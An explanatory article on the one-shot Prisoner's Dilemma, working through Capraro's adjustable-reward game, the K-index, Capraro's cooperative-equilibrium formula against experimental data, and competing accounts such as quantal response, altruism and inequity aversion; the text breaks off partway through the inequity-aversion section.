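# How cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma changes with the reward for mutual cooperation

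## The Prisoner's Dilemma with an adjustable reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners being questioned separately. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists have used it ever since as a simple model of conflict between private and common interest.

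When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Defecting earns T rather than R if the other player cooperates, and P rather than S if the other player defects. Defecting earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players need to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting earns more, and need no view about whether the other player is rational.

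The argument also depends only on the order of the four payoffs, not on how far R lies above P, so the prediction for people who care only about their own earnings is the same however large the reward is. Yet people do cooperate in this game, even when they play it once, anonymously, for money. Only experiments can show whether more of them cooperate as the reward grows, and a version of the game with an adjustable reward helps to test this.

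### Capraro's table

In *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, Capraro (2013) fixed P at 1 and S at 0 and set the other two payoffs using a single parameter, μ > 0. Each cell in the table below lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1+μ, 1+μ | 0, 2+μ |
| **Defect** | 2+μ, 0 | 1, 1 |

The number μ is the cooperation bonus: what each player gains when the pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. (Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, wrote k for the same quantity.)

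Defecting earns (2+μ) − (1+μ) = 1 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 − 0 = 1 more if the other player defects. The gain from defecting is therefore 1 whatever the value of μ, and a player who is unsure what the other will do still earns exactly 1 more on average by defecting. Dominance and Nash equilibrium both predict defection whether μ is 0.1 or 1,000. At μ = 1,000, two players who defect each earn 1,000 less than if both had cooperated, even though each gains only 1 from their own choice to defect.

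Capraro thought it natural that people should defect when μ is very small and lean towards cooperating when it is very large, and proposed a formula for how cooperation rises between these extremes. After experiments in which people played the game repeatedly, the economists Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had recently asked how strategies change with the gains from cooperating. Capraro offered his formula as an answer for a game played once.

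The table can also be read as a giving game, which makes μ easier to picture. Each player starts with one dollar and can keep it or give it up. If a player gives it up, the experimenter pays the other player 1+μ dollars. If both give, each ends with 1+μ. If neither gives, each still has 1. If only one gives, that player ends with 0 and the other with 1 + (1+μ) = 2+μ. These are the four payoffs in the table. The starting dollar adds 1 to every payoff, so it doesn't change any comparison between them. Cooperating means paying a cost c of 1 to give the other player a benefit b of 1+μ, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is 1+μ.

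The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, in which two people each own a cap and prefer the colour of the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 1+μ, then choosing whether to hand over their cap is the μ game. Raising μ makes the exchange more valuable to both, but each still loses 1 by handing over their own cap.

### Two ways of raising R

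In Capraro's table, raising R also raises T, because a player who defects on a cooperator receives the larger gift too. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0 at μ = 1, and 6, 5, 1 and 0 at μ = 4. The reward for mutual cooperation and b/c both rise from 2 to 5, but a player who defects on a cooperator still earns 1 more than by cooperating.

An experimenter can instead raise R alone. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, set T at 7 dollars, P at 2 and S at 1, and gave different groups an R of 3, 4, 5 or 6. A player who expects the other to cooperate gains 4 dollars by defecting when R is 3, but only 1 dollar when R is 6. A player who expects the other to defect gains 1 dollar by defecting, whatever R is. Defection is therefore dominant in all four games, so the textbook prediction does not change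 here either.

At R = 7, the reward equals the temptation payoff T. Defecting still earns more against a defector, but it earns the same as cooperating against a cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such borderline cases weak dilemmas. Mutual cooperation is now also a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by leaving it. At R = 8, a player who expects cooperation earns more by cooperating, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising R alone is therefore limited by T, while μ can grow without limit.

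Raising R alone makes mutual cooperation worth more and also reduces the gain from exploiting a cooperator. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that if more people cooperate at R = 6 than at R = 3 in the four games just described, either change could be the reason, or both. The μ game separates the two changes better, because the gain from defecting is always 1. But that 1 is a third of T when μ = 1 and only a sixth of T when μ = 4, so if people weigh a temptation in proportion to what is at stake, raising μ reduces temptation too. Proportional weighing is the idea behind TEMPT, one of three payoff indices that the economist Friederike Mengel proposed.

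The b/c ratio also does not generally apply when only R rises. At R = 3, cooperating costs 4 dollars if the other player cooperates and 1 dollar if the other defects, so there is no single cost to use as c. At R = 6, both costs are 1 dollar. Subtracting one dollar from every payoff in that game gives 6, 5, 1 and 0, the payoffs in Capraro's game at μ = 4. The two methods produce different series of games that have this one game in common, apart from the one-dollar shift.

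### The K-index

Researchers who want to compare games with quite different payoffs usually boil the four numbers down to one. The best known of these summaries is the K-index:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The distance from the best payoff to the worst consists of three gaps: T − R, R − P and P − S. K is the middle gap, the gain from mutual cooperation, divided by the total distance. T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and P − S is what a player gains by defecting against a defector. In the μ game the three gaps are 1, μ and 1, so K = μ/(2+μ). Because K is a ratio of differences, adding a flat show-up fee or paying in another currency does not change it.

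| Game | T | R | P | S | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| μ = 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| R alone, R = 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| R alone, R = 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

K rises quickly at first as μ grows, then more slowly. It reaches 0.5 at μ = 2, 0.8 at μ = 8, and 0.9 only at μ = 18. In the games where only R rises, each extra dollar of R increases K by one sixth.

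Authors disagree slightly about where the index came from. Grinberg and Hristova credit the psychologist Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who published the book *Prisoner's Dilemma* in 1965. Grofman and Pool's *How to Make Cooperation the Optimizing Strategy in a Two-Person Game* (1977) also attaches both names to the index. Gächter and colleagues and Charness and colleagues instead cite a later and much shorter piece, Rapoport's *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967). The quotation marks in that title suggest that the term was already in use, which fits an origin in the book.

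K's weakness is that very different games can have the same value. Capraro's game at μ = 0.4, with payoffs of 2.4, 1.4, 1 and 0, has a K of one sixth, as does the game with R = 3 in the table. In Capraro's game, a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. In the game with R = 3, defecting gains four times as much against a cooperator as against a defector. If people respond differently to those two gains, K will not capture the difference, and Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which games with equal K had different cooperation rates.

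Other indices do not do much better when researchers apply them across the whole literature. In *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that the many proposed formulas reduce to six families, and that no index they tested explained more than 7.57% of the variation in cooperation. Experiments pooled in this way differ in their participants and procedures as well as their payoffs, which adds variation that no payoff formula could capture. Payoffs may therefore matter more than the low figure suggests, and experiments that change only the reward are a better way to measure its effect.

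### Why one round

Much of the older evidence comes from people who played the same partner repeatedly. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. Charness and colleagues report that in one part of Rapoport and Chammah's work, ten pairs played each of seven games for 300 rounds. These results cannot show how the reward affects cooperation in a one-shot game, because repetition gives even a perfectly selfish player a reason to cooperate, and that reason gets stronger as the reward increases.

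A short calculation shows how. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Suppose both players use the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1−δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

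R ≥ T − δ(T − P)

With T = 7 and P = 2, the condition becomes R ≥ 7 − 5δ. If δ is one half, R must be at least $4.50, so purely selfish players could sustain cooperation at rewards of $5 and $6 but not at $3 or $4. In the μ game, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1+μ), so players need at least a 50% chance of another round when μ = 1 but only a 20% chance when μ = 4. Cooperation could thus rise with the reward even among people who care only about their own total payoff.

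Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, varied both the payoffs and the probability that play would continue, and found that the effect of each on cooperation depended on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash had earlier pointed out, in commenting on a draft of Flood's account of the hundred-round game, that the players' failure to defect throughout did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

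Selfish players may cooperate in a repeated game even when they know which round is last. As Charness and colleagues recount, the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing a partner committed to returning cooperation is enough to make selfish players cooperate until near the end. Giving people a new partner each round removes the prospect of reward or revenge. But if players learn the result of each round, someone exploited by an early partner may be warier with the next one, and Gächter and colleagues note that three studies of this type all reported such effects. A clean test has each player make one choice with a stranger, or several choices without learning any results until the end.

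### One version each, or several

The experimenter can then choose between two designs. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version of the game, and the experimenter compares cooperation rates across groups. If people are assigned to rewards at random and the groups are large enough, a difference in cooperation rates is an effect of the reward. Because each person sees only one version, nobody can guess what the experimenter is varying. The drawback is that each person makes only one choice. If half of a group cooperates, the experimenter can't tell whether half of its members would cooperate at any reward and the other half never would, or whether every member was wavering and might have gone either way. This is less of a problem for testing Capraro's formula, because Capraro offers it as a prediction of average behaviour in a population and says it does not predict what individuals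 will do.

A within-subjects design gives each person several versions of the game. Unlike a comparison of groups, it can show who switches and at what reward, such as someone who defects at μ = 1 and cooperates at μ = 4. It also needs fewer participants, because differences between people do not affect the comparison. However, only the payoffs change from one screen to the next, so participants may feel that they are supposed to react to them. They may also learn as they go. Charness and colleagues warn that such designs can produce spurious effects. They also worry that the common practice of paying for one choice drawn at random adds uncertainty that a single, certain payment does not have. To address the objection to within-subjects designs, Gächter and colleagues ran the same eight games both within and between subjects.

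## Capraro's formula for the rise in cooperation

Capraro's formula grew out of experiments on a different game, the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two identical pieces of luggage, and each owner claims a sum in compensation. The airline pays both owners the lower of the two claims, then moves a fixed amount, the penalty, from the owner who claimed more to the one who claimed less. Suppose claims can range from 180 to 300 and the penalty is more than 1. The best reply to a claim of 300 is 299, which earns 299 plus the penalty, so nobody should claim 300. Once 300 is ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 299, then 298, and so on down to 180. The only Nash equilibrium is for both owners to claim 180.

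Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 50 students make one claim with a penalty of 180 cents and one with a penalty of 5 cents, with other games in between. At the high penalty, about 80% claimed the minimum and the average claim was 201. At the low penalty, about 80% claimed the maximum and the average was 280. Goeree and Holt also report an earlier experiment in which people played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim between 80 and 200. At penalties of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80, the average claims in the last three rounds were 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81. The average fell with each increase in the penalty except the one from 20 to 25.

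These results led Capraro to expect a similar shift in the Prisoner's Dilemma as μ changes. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* points out that the full Traveler's Dilemma has no dominant choice, because a player who expects a high claim does better with a fairly high claim than with the minimum. A self-interested player can therefore make a high claim if they believe the other player will too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player earns more by defecting whatever they expect the other player to do. A theory of why cooperation rises with μ therefore has to explain why people give up money, as well as what they expect of each other.

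### Two forecasts

Capraro assumes that people forecast how the game would go if they acted alone and how it would go if they acted together, instead of thinking as separate individuals from the start. They then play by the more optimistic forecast. Capraro calls each way of grouping the players a coalition structure, and a game with two players has only two. In the selfish structure, each player looks after their own payoff, and in the cooperative structure, the pair acts like a single player who wants the largest total payoff.

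In the selfish forecast, both players defect and each gets P, which is 1 in the μ game. Neither can gain by switching to cooperation alone, so Capraro treats this payoff as certain.

If the pair acts as one, it compares the totals: 2R for mutual cooperation, T + S if only one cooperates, and 2P for mutual defection. In the μ game these are 2+2μ, 2+μ and 2, so the pair chooses mutual cooperation. But each player could still earn more by abandoning the plan, and the forecast has to allow for that. Capraro weighs two amounts:

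- The incentive to leave is T − R, the extra payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates.
- The risk in leaving is R − P, the loss compared with mutual cooperation if the other player defects too.

The probability that a player abandons the plan is the incentive's share of the two amounts together:

probability of defection = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (R − P)] = (T − R) / (T − P)

A player who sticks to the plan gets R if the other does the same and S if the other defects. Weighting these payoffs by their probabilities gives the cooperative forecast:

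value of cooperating = [R(R − P) + S(T − R)] / (T − P)

If this value is no higher than P, the players defect. In the μ game, the incentive is 1 and the risk is μ, so the probability of defection is 1/(1+μ). The value of cooperating is (1+μ) × μ/(1+μ) + 0 × 1/(1+μ), which equals μ. The players therefore defect unless μ is greater than the selfish forecast of 1.

### From the forecast to a cooperation rate

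When acting together looks better, Capraro restricts the game to pairs of strategies that give each player an expected payoff at least as high as the forecast, and then looks for a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game. Strategies can be mixed, meaning that a player cooperates with some probability. Capraro does not conclude that everyone cooperates, because mutual cooperation is still unstable.

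Let q be the probability that each player cooperates. Each then expects

q²(1+μ) + q(1−q)(2+μ) + (1−q)² = 1 + μq

The restriction requires 1 + μq to be at least μ, so q must be at least (μ−1)/μ. Within that limit, defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, so both players defect as often as the restriction allows. The result is Capraro's cooperative equilibrium:

cooperation rate = 0 if μ ≤ 1, and (μ−1)/μ if μ > 1

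Neither player can improve on this inside the restricted game. Cooperating less would push the other player's expected payoff below μ, which the restriction forbids, and a player who cooperated more would reduce their own expected payoff. For example, at μ = 2 each player cooperates half the time. The payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 are then equally likely, so the average payoff is 2, which matches the forecast.

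| μ | R | T | Forecast probability that the other defects | Value of cooperating | Predicted cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 33% | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 25% | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 17% | 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 9% | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 101 | 102 | 1% | 100 | 99% |

Half of the total rise happens between μ = 1 and μ = 2, and the curve then flattens. Raising predicted cooperation from 90% to 99% takes a tenfold increase in μ. The most surprising prediction is that nobody will cooperate at μ = 1, even though cooperating together doubles both players' earnings. Predicted cooperation begins only when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) exceeds 2, which is equivalent to a K-index above one third.

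The same steps work for other payoffs. If defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, so that T − R = P − S, the predicted rate simplifies to 1 − (T−R)/(R−P), as long as this is positive. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change it. If the two gains differ, q is the smallest probability that satisfies

q²R + q(1−q)(T + S) + (1−q)²P ≥ value of cooperating

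All this requires 2R to be greater than T + S. Otherwise, two players acting as one would earn at least as much in total if one cooperated and the other defected, so mutual cooperation would not clearly be their best plan. The condition always holds in the μ game, but it can fail in experiments that raise R alone. With T = 7 and S = 1, it fails at R = 3 and also at R = 4, where both totals are 8.

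### The data Capraro cites

Capraro compared the formula with two experiments on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of them, the payoffs were T = $0.20, R = $0.15, P = $0.05 and S = $0. Dividing these by $0.05 gives 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the μ game at μ = 2, so the formula predicts 50% cooperation. The experimenters recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market for short tasks. They called the game the "Profit game" for one group, in which 58% cooperated, and the "Community game" for the other, in which 65% cooperated.

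Capraro attributes the higher figure to this difference in framing. That explains the gap between the groups, but the name "Profit game" is unlikely to encourage cooperation, and 58% is still above the predicted 50%. With about 200 people in the group, the difference is a little more than two standard errors.

The other experiment used T = 10, R = 7, P = 3 and S = 0. Dividing these payoffs by 3 gives 10/3, 7/3, 1 and 0, which is the μ game at μ = 4/3, where the predicted cooperation rate is 25%. In the laboratory, 37% cooperated, but only 30 people took part, so chance could explain the difference from the prediction. The experimenters also ran the game online for a tenth of the money, and 47% of 155 people cooperated. Capraro notes that this rate does not differ significantly from the laboratory figure, but it does differ clearly from 25%. Even among the 74 online participants who answered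 every question about the payoffs correctly, 39% cooperated.

The formula's predictions are too low in both games, though they rank the games correctly. The formula may also exaggerate the effect of the reward. Between the two online experiments, cooperation rose from 47% at μ = 4/3 to 58% or 65% at μ = 2, while the predicted rate doubled from 25% to 50%. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different procedures.

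For a public goods experiment that Capraro cites, the prediction missed in the opposite direction and was too high. Players chose how much of an endowment to put in a shared pot, and each got back 0.8 times the total. With two players, putting in a dollar therefore costs the contributor 20 cents and gives the other player 80 cents. That is a b/c of 4, the same as μ = 3, and Capraro's method predicts contributions of about two thirds of the endowment. The average contribution was one half, although the most common choice was 60%. People could contribute any part of the endowment, so the result does not translate directly into a rate of all-or-nothing cooperation.

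Capraro's method fits the Traveler's Dilemma better, at least when the penalty is very low or very high. With a penalty of 5, a player who undercuts a claim of 300 by one cent gets 304 instead of 300, so the incentive to leave is 4. If the other player then claims 298, the first player gets 293, so the risk is 7. The probability of leaving is therefore 4/11. A player who stays at 300 gets 300 if the other stays and, in the worst case, 290 if the other leaves, which gives a forecast of about 296. With a penalty of 180, the cooperative forecast drops below 180, so the method predicts the minimum claim. Capraro gives the observed average at the low penalty as 295, very close to the forecast. The average in Goeree and Holt's article is 280, so the prediction is less accurate than Capraro suggests, though both figures are near the top of the range of claims.

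Penalties between the extremes are a harder test. For the experiment with claims from 80 to 200, Capraro's method predicts claims of about 196 and 191 at penalties of 5 and 10, close to the observed 195 and 186. At penalties of 20 and 50, it predicts about 181 and 151, but people ended up claiming 119 and 85. These misses do not refute Capraro's theory, because it is about games played once and those people had many rounds in which to learn. But they show that a good fit at the two ends of a curve is weak evidence of a good fit in the middle. This also applies to the μ game, where the formula's distinctive claim is about the path between no cooperation and full cooperation.

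### Treating the ratio as a probability

The ratio of incentive to incentive plus risk has some properties that a probability of defection should have. It lies between 0 and 1, rises with the temptation to defect, and falls as the potential loss grows. Many other expressions have the same properties. Capraro writes that there are "certainly many ways" to compare incentive and risk, calls this one intuitive and seemingly natural, and recommends studying others.

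This choice makes a large difference to the predicted cooperation rates. If players compare the squares of the two amounts, the probability of defection in the μ game is 1/(1+μ²), and the remaining steps give a cooperation rate of 70% at μ = 2 and 37% at μ = 4/3. The 37% exactly matches the laboratory result, which Capraro's own version underpredicts. This match is no reason to prefer squares, but it shows that two data points cannot single out one formula.

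Capraro also considers a change that would lower the predictions. The incentive to leave includes only the possible gain, T − R, but people may also defect because they fear ending up with S. One simple way to include this motive is to add P − S to the incentive. In the μ game, this makes the incentive 2 and lowers the predicted rate to 25% at μ = 2 and to zero at μ = 4/3, much further from the data.

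The prediction that cooperation rises from zero towards 100% as μ grows does not depend on Capraro's particular ratio. If people expect some defection when μ is close to zero, the cooperative forecast is below 1 and they defect. If the expected chance of defection shrinks towards zero as μ grows, the predicted cooperation rate approaches 100%. The choice of ratio affects where the rise begins and how fast it is.

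Capraro calls the probability that a player defects a "prior" probability because it cannot be measured objectively when the payoffs are the only information. This prior differs from the defection rate that the theory predicts. Players expect each other to defect with probability 1/(1+μ), but in equilibrium each defects with probability 1/μ. At μ = 2, for example, the expected rate is one third and the equilibrium rate is one half.

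The gap is small when μ is large, but if players kept correcting their forecasts to close it, the theory would no longer predict any cooperation. If players at μ = 2 expected the true defection rate of one half, the value of cooperating would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the same steps would predict defection 75% of the time. If they expected that rate, the value would fall to 0.75, less than the 1 they get by defecting, and cooperation would disappear. The same would happen at any μ, though it would take more corrections when μ is large. The theory therefore has to assume that players make one forecast and don't revise it.

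A mismatch between what people believe others will do and what others actually do is not absurd in a game played once. Goeree and Holt note that Nash equilibrium assumes the two agree, and that people who play only once have no experience to bring them into line and have to rely on introspection. The mismatch is a more serious problem if people play many times, or if they reason carefully about what others with the same forecast will do.

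It is unclear whether people make such a forecast. Capraro's probability depends on how tempted the other player is. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed a player's own penalty and the other player's penalty separately. The change in a player's own penalty entirely explained how claims responded when both penalties changed together, which suggests that people thought mainly about their own possible gains and losses. But raising the other player's penalty did lower claims when a player's own penalty was low. In the μ game both players face the same payoffs, so an experiment on that game cannot separate the influence of a player's own payoffs from that of the other player's.

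### What holds players to the forecast

Even if the probability is acceptable, it is unclear why the forecast should restrict what anyone does. A player who believes that the other will defect with probability 1/(1+μ) expects a payoff of μ from cooperating and 1+μ from defecting, so defecting still yields 1 more, as it always does in this game.

Capraro's comparison leaves out this option. It compares acting together, worth μ, with mutual defection, worth 1. But a player in a one-shot game chooses only their own move, not whether the pair acts together, so someone who thinks as an individual can accept every number in the forecast and still defect.

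Capraro answers that the forecast creates common beliefs, or a "tacit binding" between the players. The theory assumes that both players reason in terms of coalitions, that each knows the other does, and so on. Capraro considers this reasonable and thinks it may realistically describe how people think during the game. If people ask "what should we do?" before "what should I do?", comparing acting together with acting separately makes sense.

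Even so, it is odd that the players are only partly bound. They cannot defect more often than 1/μ of the time, but they do not have to cooperate fully, which would give each of them 1+μ instead of μ. A pair that could really commit itself would choose full cooperation. Capraro stops short of that because experiments find a mixture of cooperation and defection, and he rejects as too rigid several earlier theories that predict both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma will certainly cooperate. The restricted game does produce a mixture, but the main support for it is this rough match with experiments. The idea of acting together does not require players to settle for the lowest cooperation rate that meets the forecast.

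### One person or a population

In the derivation, each player chooses a probability of cooperating, so a predicted rate of 50% means that each person cooperates with probability 50%. The data Capraro cites come from people who each chose once, so they could equally reflect a mix of people who would always cooperate and people who would always defect.

The formula predicts only averages. Capraro hopes later versions will use family history, age, culture and other factors to adjust the probability of defection for each person, but argues against sorting people into selfish and cooperative types because the same person may cooperate more or less depending on the payoffs.

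A population of people who never randomise could produce the same curve. Each person might have a fixed threshold and cooperate whenever μ is above it. If half of the thresholds were below 2, two thirds below 3 and 80% below 5, the cooperation rates would match those in the table. A within-subjects experiment could distinguish the two accounts. People with fixed thresholds who cooperate at μ = 2 will also cooperate at μ = 5. If people instead randomise independently each time, at the predicted rates, one in ten should cooperate at μ = 2 and defect at μ = 5.

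The population reading fits real behaviour more naturally, since few people would decide by a mental coin toss, but it fits the derivation less well. At μ = 2, if half of the population always cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector earns 2.5. The forecast of 2 is correct on average across the population but too high for cooperators, so the rule that each player must expect at least 2 fails for the people whose behaviour it is supposed to explain.

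### Extensions and revisions

Capraro describes the theory as a first attempt and suggests several changes. One is to let players make random errors in working out the best choice. Some people would then cooperate even when μ is below 1, and the curve would no longer start abruptly. But this change adds a free parameter, the size of the errors, which researchers have to estimate from data. Capraro's main complaint about rival models is that they need such parameters and so describe behaviour without predicting it.

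Another change draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible. Capraro uses this to explain why contributions to public goods can be high in very large groups, where the chance that any given person abandons the plan is tiny. The same step would also change the prediction at the top of the μ curve, where μ = 100 and the forecast chance of defection is about 1%. If players treated that chance as zero, they would expect the full 101 from cooperating, and the predicted cooperation rate would be 100% instead of 99%. Capraro also warns that assuming people value money in proportion to the amount works well for small sums but may cause problems with large ones.

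Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, extended the concept to bargaining games, including the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They proved that each game in the class they studied has a single cooperative equilibrium without mixing, and reported that the theory accurately predicted average behaviour in an online experiment.

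Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, extended the theory to some games with more than two players and made more modest claims for it. They renamed the risk in leaving a coalition the "disincentive" and interpreted the ratio only informally as a probability. They also limited the theory to games with one Nash equilibrium and one outcome that maximises the total payoff, both symmetric. This rules out any Prisoner's Dilemma in which 2R is not greater than T + S.

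Barcelo and Capraro tested the extended theory with a game in which cooperating cost 10 cents and produced a benefit of 30 cents, which the other members of the group shared equally. With two players, this is the μ game at μ = 2. The theory predicts less cooperation in larger groups for this game, and people did cooperate less in groups of eleven than in pairs. The theory also correctly predicted the opposite effect in a public goods game, where groups of forty contributed more than groups of four. But Barcelo and Capraro called the predictions from their two experiments "quantitatively still quite off".

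## What other theories predict as the reward grows

In Capraro's model, players cooperate because they forecast what they could earn as a pair. Other theories explain cooperation by assuming that people make mistakes, care about the other player, dislike unequal outcomes, return kindness, or expect others to choose as they do. In the μ game, a cooperator gives up 1 and adds 1+μ to the other player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The theories predict different effects of μ mainly because they differ on which of these amounts people respond to.

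### Selfish players who make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the perfect calculators of standard game theory with players who sometimes pick the worse option, and who do so more often when the options are close. Each player also expects the other to make mistakes of this kind. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that fits those expectations. In the common logit version, a player who would gain g on average by defecting cooperates with probability

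1/(1 + e^(λg))

The number λ measures a player's precision, which is how reliably the player chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses either action with equal probability, and at a very high λ the player almost never chooses the worse one.

In the μ game, g is always 1, so quantal response predicts the same cooperation rate, 1/(1 + e^λ), at every μ. This rate is 27% if λ = 1 and 12% if λ = 2. It cannot exceed 50%, because a mistake-prone player still picks the better option at least half the time. *Translucent Players* (2014), a theoretical paper on cooperation in social dilemmas, rejects quantal response because experiments with a high benefit-to-cost ratio have produced cooperation rates well above 50%.

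Raising R alone, by contrast, increases the predicted cooperation rate. With T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability q gains q(7 − R) + (1 − q) on average by defecting, and this gain shrinks as R grows. If λ is 1 per dollar, the equilibrium cooperation rate is 18% at R = 3, 20% at R = 4, 23% at R = 5 and 27% at R = 6. People who care only about their own money could therefore cooperate more as R rises, because they lose less by cooperating by mistake.

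The flat line in the μ game depends on people noticing a one-dollar difference as easily at μ = 100 as at μ = 1. If they judge the dollar against the whole range of payoffs, 2+μ, the gain from defecting seems smaller as μ grows, and cooperation rises, but only towards 50%.

### Caring about the other player's payoff

Suppose a player values each dollar that the other receives at α dollars of their own. Charness and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called the weight the "coefficient of effective sympathy". Cooperating in the μ game costs this player 1 and is worth α(1+μ) to them, so they cooperate when

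α > 1/(1+μ)

Beliefs do not enter, because both the cost and the gift are the same whether the other player cooperates or defects.

The cooperation rate at any μ is the share of people whose α exceeds 1/(1+μ). People differ in how much they care about strangers, so this share rises gradually as μ grows. If everyone had the same α, cooperation would instead jump from zero to 100% at a single value of μ, which would be μ = 3 for α = 0.25. The table below shows the cooperation rates for two invented populations. In population A, α is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In population B, 30% of people have an α of zero and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

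| μ | α needed to cooperate | Population A | Population B | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 23% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% | 42% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% | 56% | 89% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99% | 69% | 99% |

Population A cooperates at a rate of μ/(1+μ), which is Capraro's curve moved one unit to the left. Population B starts to cooperate at the same point as in Capraro's formula, but its cooperation rate never exceeds 70%, because the other 30% would not give up a dollar for a gift of any size.

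A third population would match Capraro's formula exactly. Half its members have an α below one third, two thirds have an α below 0.4, and nobody has an α above 0.5. Altruism therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and data that fit Capraro's curve would fit altruism equally well. A sharper test would measure each person's α separately, for instance by asking them to divide money with a stranger, and then check whether they switch to cooperation at the μ their α implies.

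Altruists can make mistakes too. In the logit formula, an altruist's gain from defecting is 1 − α(1+μ), which falls as μ rises and eventually turns negative. With α = 0.25 and λ = 1, an altruist cooperates 38% of the time at μ = 1, 50% at μ = 3 and 82% at μ = 9. So with mistakes, cooperation can rise gradually even if everyone is equally altruistic, and it is no longer capped at 50%.

When only R rises, an altruist does have to think about the other player. The economist Yosuke Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives a cutoff for any Prisoner's Dilemma and any belief q:

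α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

The top line is the expected cost of cooperating, and the bottom line is the other player's expected benefit. In the μ game, these equal 1 and 1+μ for every q.

With T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, a player who is sure the other will defect needs an α of 0.2 to cooperate, whatever R is. A player who is sure the other will cooperate needs an α of 2 at R = 3, 1 at R = 4, 0.5 at R = 5 and 0.2 at R = 6. So when R is low, expecting cooperation discourages altruists from cooperating. At R = 3, even someone who cares about the other player as much as about themselves (α = 1) would defect against a cooperator, because defecting earns the pair 8 dollars in total and cooperating earns them 6.

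With these payoffs, cooperating becomes dominant at R = 3 once α exceeds 2, not one half as Charness and colleagues write. One half is the cutoff at R = 5. Their broader prediction still holds, because a higher R lowers the cutoff for anyone who thinks the other player might cooperate.

### Disliking inequality

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike gaps between payoffs rather than valuing the other player's payoff for its own sake. A person loses e for every dollar by which they are behind (envy) and g for every dollar by which they are ahead (guilt). In the μ game, a player who defects on a cooperator ends up 2+μ ahead. They gain 1 by defecting and lose g(2+μ) to guilt, so matching the other's cooperation requires

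g ≥ 1/(2+μ)

The required guilt is one third at μ = 1 and one sixth at μ = 4. No amount of guilt makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector, though, because that costs 1 and also leaves the cooperator 2+μ behind. The choice therefore depends on q. Hashidate's general condition for inequity-averse players becomes, in the μ game,

q·g − (1 − q)·e ≥ 1/(2+μ)

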